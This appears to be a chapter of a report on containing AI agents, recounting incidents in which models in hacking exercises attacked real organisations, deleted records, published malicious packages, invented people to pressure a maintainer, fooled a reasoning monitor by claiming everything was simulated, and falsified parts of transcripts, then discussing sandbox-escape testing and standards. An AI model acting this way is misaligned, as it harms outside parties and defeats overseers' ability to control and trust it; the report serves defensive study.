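After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the test environments, which everyone assumed had no internet connection. A configuration error had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environments to reach the internet.

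Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but this was not a second layer because it rested on the same mistaken belief about the environment. It may have made matters worse by giving models a reason to treat the real systems they encountered as part of a simulation.

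In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents across seven test runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the same exercise, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

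The assessment also contains a clear case of an agent and its reviewer failing for the same reason. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three best-studied incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated. The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure.

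The incidents took a long time to discover. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a batch of relevant records. The fourth incident happened in January but did not surface until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Before the fourth incident became public, the Office of Representative Casar in the US Congress had already objected in a letter that the earliest incident then known went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it.

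Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, and then ends the task and alerts a person. It has moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asks partners who test models without the usual safeguards to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to keep the model's access keys outside that environment.

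### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran its agents in virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems. This isolation held. But AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the only limit on how they used it was an expectation that they would keep to the exercise.

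AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage there. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

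AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access. It is also adding finer network rules and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### What outside reviewers were able to check

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that the report discloses any redactions important to their conclusions. They investigated how the agents behaved but not OpenAI's planned repairs, so their report does not provide outside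 confirmation that the new limits work.

METR's first published review of Anthropic's August risk report was even narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

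Access has improved since then. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and access to internal tools in October 2026. They may publish their findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR has also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents. METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

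Access to models and transcripts helps reviewers explain why a model misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search training data. Reviewers would also have to attack a repaired boundary to find out whether it works.

### When the model can find the flaw itself

One argument for containment was that limits do not rely on the model's judgement. OpenAI's incident weakens this argument. A model cannot argue its way past a €500 cap in a payment program, but it might find a flaw in the program that lets it exceed the cap. According to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI advises companies to assume that models can find unknown flaws and may attack the software that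 controls them.

So far, ordinary mistakes have mattered at least as much as new flaws. Anthropic's test environments and AISI's exercise had open connections, and only OpenAI's agents had to find a weakness. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models using several configuration errors, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Three organisations are too few to establish a pattern, and models are becoming more skilled.

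How much a model can do with such skill depends on what it can reach. OpenAI's agents could run their own programs for long periods and could reach a complicated server. The accounts assistant's payment tool accepts an amount, an account and a date, which leaves much less to attack. The programs the assistant writes for spreadsheets are more dangerous, so they run in a virtual machine with no network. Some limits don't depend on software in the office that a model could break. If the bank account holds €10,000 and the bank allows no overdraft, a flaw in the payment program cannot release €50,000.

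The bound may therefore depend on the model's ability, though not on its intentions. A limit that held against last year's model may not hold against its successor. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The finance office could make the same mistake without changing anything itself, because its supplier may replace the model behind the assistant.

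The objection also makes training more valuable. Anthropic argues that a model should behave well when other layers fail. In its simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A 30% failure rate, even in a simulation designed to provoke misbehaviour, is far too high for training to serve as a bound. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman of the security firm Embroidery compares relying on training alone to guarding against dishonest staff by hiring only nice people. But training and network rules usually fail for different reasons,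 so combining them keeps β low.

### Testing with a hostile model in place

Most of the security tests in earlier sections count how often an attacker changes what a model does. An assumed-compromise test skips that step. It starts with a model that is already hostile and measures how much harm it can reach. For the accounts assistant, the test could run as follows:

1. Engineers copy the whole system, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money.
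2. A tester takes the model's place and sends any tool calls she likes. A capable model with orders to do damage can then try the same.
3. For each outcome in the design table, the engineers record how much money or data left, how long it took anyone to notice, and how long it took to stop the agent.
4. They switch off one control at a time and repeat the test.

The last step shows which bounds depend on a single control. The illustrative results below cover 24 hours and assume that the clerk approves everything. A customer record is 200 characters long, so ten 5,000-character messages can carry 250 records.

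| Control switched off | Money to new accounts | Money in total | Customer records sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000 | €10,000 | 50 |
| Limits on new accounts | €10,000 | €10,000 | 50 |
| Daily budget | €1,000 | €240,000 | 50 |
| Lookup counter | €1,000 | €10,000 | 250 |
| Mail limits | €1,000 | €10,000 | 50 |
| All limits, through one shared settings file | The whole balance | The whole balance | 10,000 |

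The customer records have a reasonable fallback, because the mail limits still apply when the counter fails. The fallback for the daily budget is poor, because five €2,000 payments an hour add up to €240,000 a day. Paying from the separate bank account would bring that total back down to €10,000. Measuring how often the attacker deceives the model would not show the difference, because that rate is the same in every row.

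The measurements should come from the bank's list of payments and the mail gateway's log, not from the agent's own record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, although only on a small scale. In ITPro's article, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises firms to log every action in a store the agent cannot alter.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to run a version of this exercise. Before an evaluation, the model under test examines its sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second one. Anthropic recommends trying at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a rare escape would probably occur in one of them.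 OpenAI recommends repeating such tests continuously, since several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can together open a gap.

A test like this cannot prove that a limit holds, because it measures only the worst harm that one tester managed to cause, and a better tester might cause more. The design table gives the worst possible harm, but only if every control works as its programmers intended. If the tester gets 60 customer records out of a system designed to release 50, the company knows that something is broken. If she gets exactly 50, it knows only that she found no way past the limit.

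### Measuring usefulness on the same settings

An assistant that refuses every request has no reachable harm and no value. The company therefore needs a second measurement alongside the first, for example by replaying a month of past work. Suppose the month contained 400 tasks. Under the limits in the design table, the assistant might finish 372 without help and 20 after an approval, and fail at eight because the daily budget ran out. If a budget of €15,000 would rescue six of the eight, the manager can decide whether six tasks a month are worth another €5,000 of possible loss. (These figures are illustrative too.)

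Security and task completion must be measured with the same settings. Otherwise, a supplier could quote the security of its strictest configuration and the task completion of its most permissive one. The AgentDojo test of CaMeL avoided this by reporting both results for the same configuration, which stopped every attack but completed only half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent.

Limits that make a task impossible may also make a model less safe. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. AISI likewise suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden methods, although some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. An accounts assistant that has reached its budget should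 therefore be able to report that it cannot finish, and the software should then close the task so that the model doesn't keep looking for another way to pay.

### What standards and official guidance require

Standards and guidelines largely agree on withholding unnecessary permissions, but they differ in how binding they are and in what companies are expected to demonstrate. The European standards body ETSI words its baseline requirements for AI security as obligations for anyone who claims to meet them. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and broader. Its recommendations include having a way to override or switch off a system that does not perform as intended, and assigning people to do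 so.

OWASP has a list of ten risks for agents, separate from its list for language models. It is not a standard that a company can pass. The risks include tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, and failures that spread from one agent to another. The list also extends least privilege to "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires.

*Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) starts from "zero model trust". The guidelines recommend access controls outside the model, narrow functions, and human approval for high-stakes decisions. They also advise against giving one agent several tools, which would rule out the accounts assistant in its present form and favour a separate agent for payments. Abugharbia and colleagues wrote them to match the OWASP AI Exchange, so the agreement between the two is not independent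 support. The chapter on limiting a model's behaviour does not ask companies to calculate or test the largest possible loss.

AISI's 2026 recommendations to evaluators come closer to that. AISI advises them to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could go. The recommendations are written for laboratories that test hacking skills, not for finance offices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it concerns people's ability to oversee high-risk systems and does not limit how much damage such a system may do. A company could therefore comply with a permission rule and an oversight rule and still not know how many customer records its assistant can send out before anyone stops it.
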